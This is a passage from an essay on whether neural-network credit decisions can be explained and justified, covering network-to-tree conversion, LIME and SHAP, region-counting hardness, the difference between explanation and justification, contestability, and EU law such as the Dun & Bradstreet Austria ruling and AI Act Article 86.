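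*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that avoids most of the growth, called RENTT ("Runtime Efficient Network to Tree Transformation"). It runs the available records through the network, finds which combinations of active units occur, and builds only those branches. For these records, the tree and the network give the same outputs, apart from rounding. From measurements on small networks, Monke and colleagues estimate that RENTT would take 3 to 30 minutes to convert a network with 10,000 units. They estimate about 6·10^49 years for the earlier exact program.

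RENTT saves this time by leaving branches out. If a new applicant activates a combination of units that no earlier record did, the tree has no branch for them, and somebody has to calculate it from the original network. This is easily done by running the network on the applicant, noting which units are active, and multiplying out the weights. A lender with an ordinary ReLU network can therefore always state the exact formula behind one decision, even if it could never print the whole rule. Premise (2) is that one can state the rule in full, which is much harder.

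Even the reduced tree can have millions of nodes, where a node is a test or an end point. Networks with 12 units produced trees with 39 to 398 nodes, but a network with 96 units, which predicts the type of forest on a patch of land, produced one with 7,638,684. Each test can also involve every input at once, and Monke and colleagues call the resulting trees "too complex to understand" without further simplification.

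Networks that process images are harder still to rewrite. The mathematics covers them, since they also multiply their inputs by weights, but the published program handles only networks in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. Monke and colleagues also expect image tasks to strain the program's memory. A layer that applies 64 small filters at each of 100 × 100 positions in a picture has 640,000 units, and the path to a single decision would contain one test for each of them. Many image networks also keep only the largest of four neighbouring values, which adds up to six comparisons for each group of four. The path would end in a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses, which a doctor could verify but could hardly use to discuss a patient's X-ray.

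### LIME and SHAP

Because full statements are so long, most organisations that want to explain a network use methods that summarise it. Two of the most common, LIME and SHAP, assign each input a number for its influence on one decision. They need only the model's outputs, not its weights.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), from 2016, creates many slightly altered copies of a case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. Around the refused applicant, small alterations stay within one branch, so a basic version of LIME would recover the correct weights of 2 for income and −5 for debt. For an applicant with a good income and a debt of exactly 10,000, half the altered copies fall in the branch where debt has a weight of −2 and half in the branch where it has a weight of −5. LIME would report about −3.5, a weight that the network does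 not apply to anyone. Nguyen and colleagues warn more generally that LIME's simple formula can be unfaithful where the model bends sharply.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), introduced in 2017, borrows a method from game theory for dividing a payment among players who earned it together. SHAP divides the difference between a case's score and a baseline's score among the inputs. Suppose the baseline is an applicant with an income of 40,000 and a debt of 10,000, who scores 5. The refused applicant scores −2, a difference of −7. SHAP changes the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effects. Income receives −2 and debt receives −5. If the baseline is instead an applicant with an income of 20,000 and the same debt, who scores 1, income receives +2 and debt again receives −5. Changing only the baseline therefore changes whether the refused applicant's income counts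 against them or in their favour.

Monke and colleagues use the branch formula for a third account. They report the weights, here 2 for income and −5 for debt, and the product of each weight and the applicant's figure, here +6 and −10. With the constant of 2, these products add up to −2. They call such figures the "ground truth" and compare them with the results of LIME, SHAP and other methods. On the simple function 4·x1 + x2 + 0.001·x3, RENTT recovered the weight of 4 for the first input. On realistic data, the other methods' figures differed from RENTT's by at least 150 percent of their typical size, and sometimes by more than 10,000 percent.

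These percentages exaggerate how wrong LIME and SHAP are. Part of the gap comes from different baselines, as in the lender's example, and Monke and colleagues acknowledge that "importance" can mean several things. RENTT's figures accurately describe what the network multiplied by what, but an applicant may want a comparison with a typical customer, which those figures don't provide.

In a more convincing test, Monke and colleagues applied LIME and SHAP both to a network and to the tree that RENTT had made from it. Both methods use only a model's outputs, which are the same for the network and the tree, so the explanations should match except for random variation in the sampling. For models that sort cases into categories, the explanations differed by between 14 and 277 percent. The researchers suggest that very small average figures may inflate some of these percentages, but explanations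 that change when the model's behaviour doesn't are a weak basis for telling someone why they were refused.

### Why the number of branches is hard to find

Aytekin reduced 16 branches to five by hand, but there is probably no fast method that finds the shortest complete statement of the rule for every network. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) proves that even a much simpler task is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

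The task is to decide whether a network has more than a fixed number of linear regions, where a region is a set of inputs on which the network computes a single linear formula. Researchers use at least six definitions of a region, and the hardness result holds for the four that depend only on the network's outputs. It applies to every network design with two or more layers of units and to any fixed number of regions, including one. So there is probably no fast general way to tell whether an elaborate network computes only one weighted sum. An earlier proof (Wang, 2022) covered only networks that get deeper as the number of inputs grows.

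The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Take the puzzle "x1 is false, and at least one of x1 and x2 is true", and write 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression

g = 1 − max(0, x1) − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2)

equals 1 for the only solution, x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, and 0 for the other three combinations. A further ReLU unit, max(0, g − 0.6), therefore outputs 0.4 for the solution and zero for the rest. The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which mean nothing in the puzzle but might produce a positive output. Stargalla and colleagues prevent this by subtracting an amount that is zero when every input is exactly 0 or 1 and grows as an input moves away from those values. The finished network outputs zero everywhere if the puzzle has no solution, and has a small bump at each solution if it has any. Anyone who could quickly tell whether such a network has more than one region could quickly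 solve any puzzle of this kind, including those with hundreds of statements.

For networks with one layer of units, like the lender's, it is easy to decide whether there is more than one region, but counting the regions exactly is still hard when there are many inputs. For networks with two or more layers, it is also intractable in general to decide whether two networks always give the same output, so a lender that updates such a network may be unable to prove that the new version applies the same rule as the old one.

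These results are about the worst case. A particular network may be easy to analyse, as the lender's is, and checking whether a given combination of active units can occur is fast for any ReLU network. But although every network has a complete and finite list of criteria, that list is not guaranteed to be short.

### Smooth units have no finite list

The construction depends on units whose graphs are made of straight pieces. Many language models instead use smooth units such as GELU, whose graph looks like a ReLU's but curves gradually where the ReLU's bends sharply.

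If the smooth function ln(1 + e^(x2 − 1)) replaces the lender's second unit, the score of an applicant whose income exceeds their debt falls at a rate of 3.5 points per extra 10,000 of debt when the debt is 10,000, 4.2 points when it is 20,000 and 4.6 points when it is 30,000. The rate is different at every level of debt, so no part of the curve, however short, is straight. Aytekin treats a smooth unit as one with infinitely many straight parts, which gives a tree of infinite width even for one unit, and concedes that this "might not be a useful result".

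Engineers can approximate the curve with a few straight lines, but the tree then no longer matches the network exactly. The tree also grows much faster, since 12 units with ten straight parts each allow 10^12 branches, compared with 4,096 for 12 ReLUs. Language models present another obstacle because they multiply together quantities calculated from the text, which produces curves even without smooth units.

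A smooth function at the end of a network doesn't prevent it from being rewritten as branches. The logistic function that turns the lender's score into a probability always rises with the score, so checking whether the probability is above 50 percent is equivalent to checking whether the score is above 0.

A language model reads only a limited set of words and word parts, so a finite table of all its possible inputs must exist. But with 50,000 such pieces, there are about 10^47 texts just ten pieces long, and a table with a row for each would record the model's answers without grouping them under any criterion. The model's rule is still arithmetic that one can write down and run. If "explained by quantitative criteria" means only this, every model qualifies, including those that nobody understands.

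### What an exact branch settles

For a small ReLU network, premise (2) is true in the demanding sense, and the branches establish several things that a summary such as LIME cannot. The refused applicant can check that 2·3 − 5·2 + 2 equals −2, and so be certain what the lender's computer calculated. They also know which changes would have reversed the decision. Because the list of branches covers everyone, it can be used to prove general claims about the rule, with a certainty that testing a million applicants would not give. For example, no applicant can raise their score by taking on more debt, because the weight on debt is −5, −2, −3 or 0 and the score does not jump where branches meet.

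The algebra would be the same and the branches just as exact if x2 were the applicant's shoe size, so writing a criterion as a branch does not show that it is relevant to repayment.

Writing the criterion as a branch also does not show that it causes repayment. The applicant could borrow 5,000 from a relative, pay off part of the registered debt, and apply again with a registered debt of 15,000. The score would rise from −2 to 0.5 and the lender would approve the loan, although the applicant would owe as much as before. The branch correctly predicts the lender's decision, but the applicant has not necessarily become more likely to repay.

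How reliable a branch is depends on the records behind it, but its formula looks the same whether it is based on 5,000 loans or one. The second lender from the previous section, whose network counts extra debt only above 18,000, can also give this applicant an exact branch. Its formula is 2·x1 − 5·x2 + 4.4, so with a debt of 20,000 they need an income above 28,000, rather than the 40,000 the first lender requires. Both branches completely and correctly describe what each lender does, but the applicant still doesn't know which lender has judged them better.

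People can also agree on every number in a branch and still disagree about whether the branch is fair. The lender's formula treats 20,000 borrowed for a nursing degree the same as 20,000 borrowed for a car. The branch makes this easy to see, which is an advantage over a loan officer's unexplained impression, but the arithmetic doesn't justify counting the two debts equally.

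## From stating a branch to justifying it

The applicant with an income of 30,000 and a debt of 20,000 can now see the whole rule for their case. The score is 2·x1 − 5·x2 + 2, which comes to −2, so the lender refuses the loan. According to premise (3), a decision stated in this way is objective. An applicant who hears this will probably take it to mean that the refusal was well founded, not just that the lender calculated the score correctly. The calculation cannot show that the refusal was well founded, because it uses the 2, the −5 and the constant without justifying them.

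### Explanation and justification

An explanation is an account of how or why a decision came about. A justification gives reasons why the decision, or the rule behind it, is a good one. In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) use the words in much the same way for legal decisions, where an explanation identifies the main factors that led to a decision and a justification adds why the decision is right and just. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on the records an organisation should keep of its decisions, links how a decision arose to the evidence, and why it holds to the rule and the decider's authority.

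People confuse stating a branch with justifying it partly because someone who asks "why was I refused?" may want either. Lazar (2022) notes in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that one can explain an act by its causes, such as the procedure an official followed, or by the official's reasons for acting. Stating the branch explains the refusal by its causes.

Suppose the lender decided applications by tossing a coin. A physicist with a fast camera could measure the coin's speed and spin and calculate why it landed on tails. This explanation would be complete, numerical and checkable by anyone, but it would give no reason to refuse the loan. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, points out that people happily settle some minor matters by tossing a coin, without ever asking for its trajectory. They can justify this because little is at stake and the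 toss favours nobody, which they know without measuring anything.

A decision can also have a justification but no known explanation. A judge might acquit a defendant after border records prove that the defendant was abroad on the day of the crime. The records may have persuaded the judge, or the judge may simply have liked the defendant. Even the judge may not know which. The acquittal is still justified, and anyone can confirm this from the records and the law.

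The philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced terms for this difference in 1938. The context of discovery is how someone arrived at a claim, and the context of justification is the reasons for accepting it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept this structure because it fits their experiments, regardless of how he thought of it.

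In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) applies these terms to credit scoring. The model's internal logic belongs to discovery. A justification would set out the facts of the case, the rules that apply to them, and an argument connecting the two. Górski thinks that explanation software often gives applicants something like a record of which neurons fired in a judge's brain during a hearing, which nobody expects a judge to publish. A court that relies on an expert witness cannot justify its ruling just by saying that the expert decided the case, and Górski thinks that a bank likewise cannot justify its decision just by saying that the score decided it.

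This seems right for a single decision, but discovery and justification are harder to keep apart when one rule decides thousands of cases. Suppose the lender defended its refusal by saying that debts above 18,000 are dangerous. This might be an excellent reason, but it would support a different rule, because the lender's network would also refuse someone with an income of 30,000 and a debt of 17,000. The lender must know which rule it is using to justify that rule, and an exact branch helps it find out.

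### Four answers to one question

The first lender's formula subtracts more for each extra 10,000 of debt once the debt passes 10,000. The second lender's formula does so only above 18,000. If an applicant asks the first lender why its formula changes at 10,000, the lender could answer that training stopped at that value, that past cases support it, that debt causes default, or that it is fair to treat people this way.

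"Training stopped there" explains the number but gives no reason to use it. The answer is true, though with different starting weights or another year's records, training might have stopped at 18,000. It would be just as true if somebody had accidentally swapped the columns for repaid and defaulted loans, and the network had learned to reward the worst borrowers.

To show that past cases support the number, the lender has to look at people who get different scores from the two formulas. For an income of 30,000 and a debt of 18,000, the first network gives a score of −1, or a 27 percent chance of repayment. The second gives 1.4, or 80 percent. If the lender finds 100 past borrowers with roughly these figures and 78 of them repaid, its formula is badly wrong about them, and the second formula, with its later change at 18,000, fits much better. If only 30 repaid, the lender's formula fits much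 better. The weights are the same in both cases, so the lender can find out which formula fits only by checking the loan records. It should do this before it starts using the network, because afterwards it will refuse everyone with these figures and collect no more records that could reveal the mistake.

"Debt causes default" is a stronger claim. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) retells a medical case in which a well-supported pattern was causally misleading. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model for pneumonia patients had linked asthma to a lower risk of death. Patients with asthma had died less often because they monitored their breathing and came to hospital earlier, and because doctors considered them high-risk and treated them faster and more intensively. A hospital that used the model to send such patients home would have denied them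 the treatment that lowered their risk.

Debt might cause default because payments on old loans leave less money for the new one, or an insecure job might cause both. If an insecure job causes both, debt would still predict default, and that may be enough for a lender that only wants to know whom to refuse. But the lender should not then tell applicants that paying off their debts will make them safer borrowers. To test whether debt causes default, the lender could compare borrowers whose debts a charity had cancelled by lottery with those who entered the lottery and lost. To justify a threshold of 10,000 rather than 18,000, it would also have to show that the effect grows at around 10,000.

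The answer about fairness can fail even if the other two succeed. Suppose much of the debt above 10,000 comes from hospital bills. Some people will say that a lender should not further disadvantage people who have been ill. Others will say that all borrowers should be held responsible for the risk they bring, whatever its cause. Some facts are relevant to this dispute, such as how many of the refused applicants had been ill and whether other lenders would accept them. But repayment data could not settle it, because the two sides may agree about which loans were repaid and still disagree about what is fair.

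### How much evidence a branch has

The statistical answer is the easiest to test, and the lender can test each branch separately. Suppose 300 past borrowers fell in one branch and 270 of them repaid. The observed rate is 90 percent, but it would probably be slightly different for another 300 borrowers of the same kind. Statisticians therefore report a 95 percent interval, calculated by a method that produces an interval containing the underlying rate at least 95 times in 100. Here the interval runs from about 86 to 93 percent.

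If only three borrowers fell in the branch and all three repaid, the observed rate is 100 percent, which looks better, but the interval runs from about 29 to 100 percent. If the underlying rate were 29.2 percent, the probability of all three repaying would be 0.292³, or 2.5 percent, and the method rules out only rates that would make the result less likely than that.

Whether this is enough evidence depends on the lender's limit on the chance of default, which was 10 percent with the earlier costs of 9 and 1, and 20 percent with costs of 4 and 1. In the large branch, the interval for the default rate runs from 7 to 14 percent. This is well below the 20 percent limit but includes 10 percent, so even 300 records do not show whether these borrowers are above or below the lower limit. In the branch with three borrowers, the default rate could be anything up to 71 percent, so the records do not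 show whether it is below either limit.

The calculation also somewhat overstates the strength of the lender's evidence. It treats borrowers as independent, although a recession can make many default together. The lender should use records that played no part in training, because the learning algorithm chose the branch's boundaries and formula to fit the training records. If the lender calculates an interval for each of 62 branches, as many as the Wells Fargo network had in its training data, it should expect about three of the intervals to miss their branch's underlying rate by chance.

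A good repayment rate also supports only part of a branch. The branch gives different people different scores, and a repayment rate of 270 out of 300 does not show that each extra 10,000 of debt should lower a person's score by five points. To test the formula, the lender has to check whether it ranks people correctly within the branch. The program by Sudjianto and colleagues does this and also tests each formula outside its branch. One of their networks learned to separate two rings of points, one inside the other. The formula for a branch with 60 points correctly ranked a random pair from different rings 92 percent of the time within the branch, but only 50 percent of the time across all the training data, which is no better than guessing.

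Some branches contain no past cases, like the empty regions that Aytekin found in a small network. A student with no income and no debt falls in the lender's fourth branch, where neither unit is active and everyone scores −1. If the lender has never lent to anyone like this, no record directly supports the refusal. The student's score is the constant at the end of the network's formula, and training adjusted that constant to fit other people's records.

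### When branches can share evidence

A defender of the network can reply that the lender's four formulas all come from the same nine weights, so the records in one branch help to set the formulas in others. Suppose thousands of past borrowers had debts below 10,000 and incomes above their debts. Their records helped to set the weight of 2 on income, which the network also uses for people with larger debts. Even if only three borrowers had ever fallen in the refused applicant's branch, its weight on income would still be based on thousands of records.

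This reply is good but incomplete, because those thousands of records did not help set the extra deduction for high debt. For anyone with a debt below 10,000, the second unit outputs zero, so changing its weight of −3 would not change that person's score. The learning algorithm therefore does not adjust that weight when it processes their record. Of the five points that the refused applicant loses for each 10,000 of debt, two come from a weight that low-debt borrowers helped to set. The other three come from a weight set only by people with debts above 10,000. If there were only three such people, their records alone determined that weight.

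Sharing a weight also helps only if the pattern behind it continues from one branch to the next. It is plausible that income matters about as much for somebody with a debt of 11,000 as for somebody with 9,000, but much less plausible that this holds for a debt of 200,000. In the example with the two rings, the pattern changes direction around the circle, so a formula from one side is useless on the other. In the FICO credit records, however, the formulas from some of the ten largest branches also ranked people in other branches well. A small branch next to one of these has reasonable indirect support.

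The lender can test this by pooling its thin branches, such as those with fewer than ten past cases, and checking on new loans whether the network is calibrated for the pool. If it is, borrowing evidence works on average. A few branches might still be far too strict and others far too lenient, so the test supports the practice in general more than it supports the formula for any one applicant.

### Whether reading the rule is enough

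Selbst and Barocas argue that many people confuse two problems when they hope to skip such tests by reading the rule and seeing whether it makes sense. A model is inscrutable if people cannot follow its rules even when they have them. It is nonintuitive if they can follow the rules but cannot see why anyone should expect them to hold. Writing out the branches helps only with the first problem. After that, people usually rely on intuition to judge whether the rules are sound.

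Intuition works well in the asthma case, because doctors know that asthma does not protect anyone from pneumonia. Selbst and Barocas ask what the same doctors should make of a model that linked survival to skin cancer. The link might be an accident of the data or something real that nobody had noticed, and the doctors' expertise would not help them tell which. Intuition can also lead people to accept a model too easily. One model built to tell wolves from huskies relied on snow in the background, and everyone can think of a reason why wolves would appear in snow. While writing, Selbst and Barocas found that they disagreed about which animal had been in the snow, and the story would have been just as convincing with huskies there instead.

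They recommend that organisations document how they built a model and why. A lender may want to minimise defaults, maximise profit or reach people whom other lenders overlook, and each aim leads to different data and a different target. It may refuse everyone with a predicted default rate above 50 percent, or have a person review everyone between 40 and 60. The branches don't show these choices, so documenting them would help an outsider judge them. But nobody chose the 10,000, so the documents could only describe the training that produced it and cite the past cases.

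Zerilli is more optimistic about explanations. He argues that a brief account of a decision is often enough for judging it, if the account also predicts what the system will do in other cases. When a town council bans tall buildings, residents need to know that the council wanted to protect the area's recreational facilities and believed the ban would do so, but they do not need scans of the councillors' brains. Similarly, someone who learns that a model associates Hispanic heritage with crime already knows enough to challenge its scores. Zerilli does not require the account to match the model's internal calculations.

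The lender's branch easily meets this standard, since it is short and predicts the score perfectly. But Zerilli concedes that such an explanation only "purports" to justify a decision. It lets someone who already knows the standards of prudent lending assess the decision, but it does not supply those standards. He also concedes that when a correlation is baffling and nobody can trace it to a third factor, even a rich explanation may leave a reviewer unable to tell whether the decision was justified. So he and Selbst and Barocas disagree mainly about how often this happens. Most reviewers could assess a deduction for high debt, because the idea is familiar. They would find it harder to assess whether the deduction should begin at 10,000 or 18,000, because both numbers sound reasonable.

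### Validating the whole model

Another view is that nobody needs to justify the branches one by one. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, holds that an output is justified if a reliable algorithm produced it. Evidence of reliability can come from mathematical proofs, measured accuracy, the skill of the people involved and the research practices around the algorithm. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), discussing this view, notes that one can establish that an algorithm is reliable without understanding its inner workings. *Grounds for trust* (2019) compares a reliable algorithm to a reliable espresso machine. If a reliable machine made a good cup today, one can expect a good cup tomorrow, which would not follow if a bad machine had made today's cup by luck.

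This view explains how "training stopped there" could become part of a justification. If a training procedure has repeatedly produced accurate models, that is a reason to trust the model it produced this time. The reason still comes from the procedure's record on new cases, which is outside the weights.

A model with a good overall record can still have a very bad branch. Suppose a model is right about 9,500 of 10,000 applicants. If 100 of the applicants fell in one branch, the model could be wrong about all 100 and still be 95 percent accurate. Someone who justifies the branch by the model's reliability could answer that the process that should be reliable is "the model, applied to people in this branch". But then the lender has to test that branch, and three cases, for example, would be too few to show that a branch is reliable. Philosophers call this the generality problem for theories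 that base justification on reliability. It closely resembles the reference class problem, since in both someone has to decide how narrowly to describe the case before measuring a rate.

Supporters of the view accept that further evidence can outweigh a model's good record. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), for example, calls the reasons that reliability provides "defeasible". But the view gives little guidance when a capable person disagrees with the model. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) says that the view resolves such disagreements only if either the model or the experts are demonstrably more reliable, which happens rarely, if at all, according to the paper. That may be too pessimistic, since Grove and colleagues found that formulas did substantially better than experts in at least a third of their studies. In many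 of the remaining studies, though, neither was clearly ahead.

Selbst and Barocas call careful validation essential but "not enough", because a model can predict its target accurately even when the basis for its predictions is unfair or the target is the wrong one. This objection seems decisive against validation as a complete justification, but it does not refute the weaker claim that validation is the best evidence for the statistical answer, especially in branches with many cases.

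### Contesting one decision

An applicant usually cares less about the whole model than about their own refusal. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) therefore reserves "justification" for the question of whether an organisation may use a model at all. The developers and the organisation have to show that it may, and experts have to do most of the checking. Contestability concerns a single past decision. A decision is contestable if the person affected has information they can use to demand its reversal, or at least a review. Here the applicant has to find the error.

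Huang and Grote ask whether counterfactual explanations provide such information. These describe a change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision, such as "the lender would have approved the loan if your income had been above 40,000". They are easy to produce and understand. They also suit applicants who accept the decision and want to do better next time, a goal Huang and Grote call recourse. Someone who thinks the decision was wrong needs different information.

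Suppose the refused applicant's debt is 15,000, but a clerk typed 20,000. The lender can truthfully choose to tell the applicant either that an income above 40,000 would have been enough or that a debt below 16,000 would have been enough. Only the second statement would alert the applicant to the error. Huang and Grote, who discuss a similar mistake in a mortgage application, suggest showing applicants the data on file. The full sum for the branch would also show the applicant the wrong debt figure.

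Another of their cases is about a model that predicts chronic fatigue. It rates a vegan man as high risk, and the explanation is that his risk would not have been high if he ate meat. Vegans often do get too little iron, so the pattern is sound in general. But this man has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The explanation lets him challenge the prediction, provided that he knows enough about iron, fatigue and his own illness. Even if the model were 95 percent accurate, he would have a good argument that he is among the 5 percent it gets wrong.

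Discrimination is harder to uncover. Suppose a hiring model rejects a woman who is not white. Changing only her sex or only her race might make no difference, while changing both would get her an interview. To rule out discrimination, one has to test every combination. Ten forbidden characteristics require 1,023 tests, even if each has only one alternative value. An employer that picks which results to disclose can leave out the damaging one. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) likewise concludes that counterfactuals, LIME and other common methods are of limited value to people who want to contest a decision.

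Huang and Grote propose letting applicants run a limited number of their own queries on the model, with help from a case worker who knows the field. Without a limit, somebody could collect enough answers to copy the model or infer private information. If the lender published its four branches, applicants could test as many changes as they liked. They would find that race and sex never alter the score, since neither is an input. The score could still be unfair, because unequal pay could have lowered an applicant's income.

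### Whether people could meet the same standard

Critics object that this holds models to a double standard. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) observes that hiring committees tell candidates that their references were unconvincing or that they lack experience, and never describe what happened in the members' brains. Zerilli adds that if a machine takes over a person's job, the norms for that job should usually apply to it unchanged. A loan officer could not say why they weight debt exactly as they do, so it seems unreasonable to demand this of a network.

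The objection succeeds against anyone who wants a separate justification for every weight. A lender should not have to show why a weight is −3 rather than −2.9 if the difference hardly affects anybody. But "you lack experience" is a reason that a candidate can compare with their CV and the job's requirements. Asking the lender for evidence that debts above 10,000 go with more defaults is asking for the same kind of reason. The lender does not have to explain the network's inner workings to provide it, just as the committee does not have to explain what happened in its members' brains.

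We also have reason to ask more of a model than of a person. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that a duty to give reasons improves human decisions before they are made. Officials who know they will have to defend a decision take more time over it and worry about what a court or their colleagues will think. A model's prediction is the same whether or not software later produces an explanation for it. The duty might still influence the people who build the model, though Wasserman Rozen and colleagues expect this effect to be weaker. The effect would probably be stronger if the lender had to justify its branches before using them, while the developers could still change the network.

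*Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives three further grounds. A model repeats the same decision across thousands of cases, nobody can cross-examine it, and its exact scores allow exact tests. The last seems the most important for the charge of a double standard. If a lawyer asks a loan officer whether they would have approved the same person with a debt of 15,000, the officer can only guess. Anyone with access to the lender's network can quickly find out that it would have approved them. The lender can easily meet a demand that the officer cannot, so it is not unfair to expect more of the lender.

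*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* avoids the double standard in another way, by basing the demand for transparency on the threat that opaque decisions pose to people's autonomy. This threat is the same whether a person or a machine decides, so applicants could ask for better reasons from loan officers too.

Some critics of individual explanations would prefer an independent body to certify models, as regulators do with medicines. Huang and Grote object that this leaves individuals with no way to act on their own case. A certificate that the lender's model is right 95 percent of the time would barely help the student with no income and no debt, whose branch contains no past cases.

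## What the law accepts as an explanation

Legislators in the European Union and the United States have given individuals a right to reasons for some automated decisions. To see what these rights require, suppose the lender has to write to the applicant with an income of 30,000 and a debt of 20,000. It could send the formula for the applicant's branch:

> Your score was 2 × 3 − 5 × 2 + 2 = −2. We approve applications that score above 0.

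It could name the main factor:

> The main reason for our decision was the amount of your existing debt.

Or it could try to justify the refusal:

> We refuse a loan when we think the borrower is more likely to default than to repay. Of 200 past borrowers with an income and debt close to yours, 150 defaulted. If we have your income or debt wrong, or something about your situation makes this comparison misleading, please tell us and a member of staff will review your application.

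The 200 borrowers are as imaginary as the lender.

### The Austrian phone contract

The main European ruling on such letters is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A mobile phone company refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a firm that specialises in such assessments.

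CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and the authority ordered the firm to provide it. The firm had already told CK her score and said that it weighted certain social and demographic facts about her equally. It went to court, arguing that it did not have to disclose more because of a trade secret. In 2019 the court held that this information was not enough for her to understand the score, which was also puzzling because it suggested that her credit standing was very good.

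The firm disclosed nothing further, so CK asked a court in Vienna to enforce the ruling. An expert appointed by that court listed what the firm should give her: her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. This is close to what we have called a branch. The expert also wanted a list of scores the firm had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check whether the firm had told her the truth.

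The Viennese court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR requires. The judges answered that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The firm still had to give an explanation, however complex its calculations were. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result.

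They based this on the purpose of the right, which is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. Even a perfectly accurate formula can be useless for that purpose.

### Applying the ruling to the lender

The lender would probably fail if it argued that 2 × 3 − 5 × 2 + 2 is not a complex formula, because in its first letter the lender did not even identify the 3 as income and the 2 as debt. The lender could fix the letter by adding a sentence: "We would have approved the loan if your income had been above 40,000, or if your debt had been below 16,000." This is the kind of information the judges suggested, and the lender can calculate it exactly from the branch. The ruling therefore does not prevent a lender from explaining a decision by quantitative criteria, as long as the applicant can understand them.

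If the lender mentioned only income, the statement could still hide a typing error in the debt figure, as Huang and Grote warned. The GDPR addresses this separately by entitling applicants to see the data held about them.

The second letter, which names only the debt, is probably too short. According to the judgment, the person must be able to understand which of their data the firm used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The press release is not binding, but the addition fits the requirement to explain the procedure.

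The third letter has the opposite problem. It gives evidence for the refusal but never mentions that a network calculated a score. The lender could have sent the same letter if it had used a different network, or none. A good reason for refusing someone may not describe the procedure "actually applied", so the lender would also have to describe its rule.

CK could understand a short explanation, but she could not easily check whether it was true, which is why the expert had asked for the formula and the other scores. The judges did not give her an automatic right to either. If a firm thinks the required information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the judges held that EU law does not allow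 this blanket rule. The compromise seems reasonable, but it means that an applicant who suspects a false explanation may need an official or a judge to check it.

The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Since a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, this includes a score calculated by one company if another company "draws strongly" on it to decide about a contract. So the phone company in CK's case would not have avoided the rule just by having an employee sign the letter.

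### The Consumer Credit Directive

For loans to consumers, the EU has a more specific rule in Article 18(8) of its 2023 Consumer Credit Directive. It applies whenever the assessment of an applicant involves automated processing of personal data. Górski points out that this is a much lower threshold than the GDPR's. The applicant can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, which must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, and its significance and effects on the decision. The applicant can also express a view and request a review.

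As adopted, the directive required member states to apply these rules from 20 November 2026. A directive works through national laws, so the applicant would normally rely on their own country's version, which may differ in wording and timing.

The formula in the first letter gives part of the logic but is barely understandable. The second letter leaves out the logic. The third would need the same addition as under the GDPR and a statement about the risks of automated processing, such as the risk that the network may produce wrong results for people in unusual circumstances.

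Article 18(3) of the directive comes closer to requiring a justification. It requires lenders to base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and the information must be necessary and proportionate. A lender whose network used shoe size would violate this rule however clearly it explained the network. The rule limits which inputs the lender may use, but it does not oblige the lender to defend the −5 in its formula to the applicant.

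### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains a third right. *Article 86*, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, gives people the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from an organisation that uses certain high-risk systems to make decisions about them. The organisation has to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

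The Act treats credit scoring as high-risk, but Article 86 applies only to the extent that no other EU law provides the same right. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already provides that right. This is probably correct for most consumer loans, though the words "only to the extent" might mean that Article 86 still covers whatever the Directive leaves out. Article 86 matters more outside credit scoring. According to a recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*, the right is meant for decisions based "mainly" on a system's output. A job candidate could therefore use it even if a recruiter made the final choice, provided the recruiter relied mainly on the model's output.

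It is unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general start date, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions. But the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that these include the rules that classify a system as high-risk. If no system in this group legally counts as high-risk before then, Article 86 does not yet apply to any system.

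The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use on that date, unless their design later changes significantly. This exemption seems to favour the later start, since it would be odd to give people a right in 2026 and take it away in 2027. A private employer who began using a model in 2026 and never significantly redesigned it might therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, but public authorities must comply by August 2030.

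### Specific reasons in the United States

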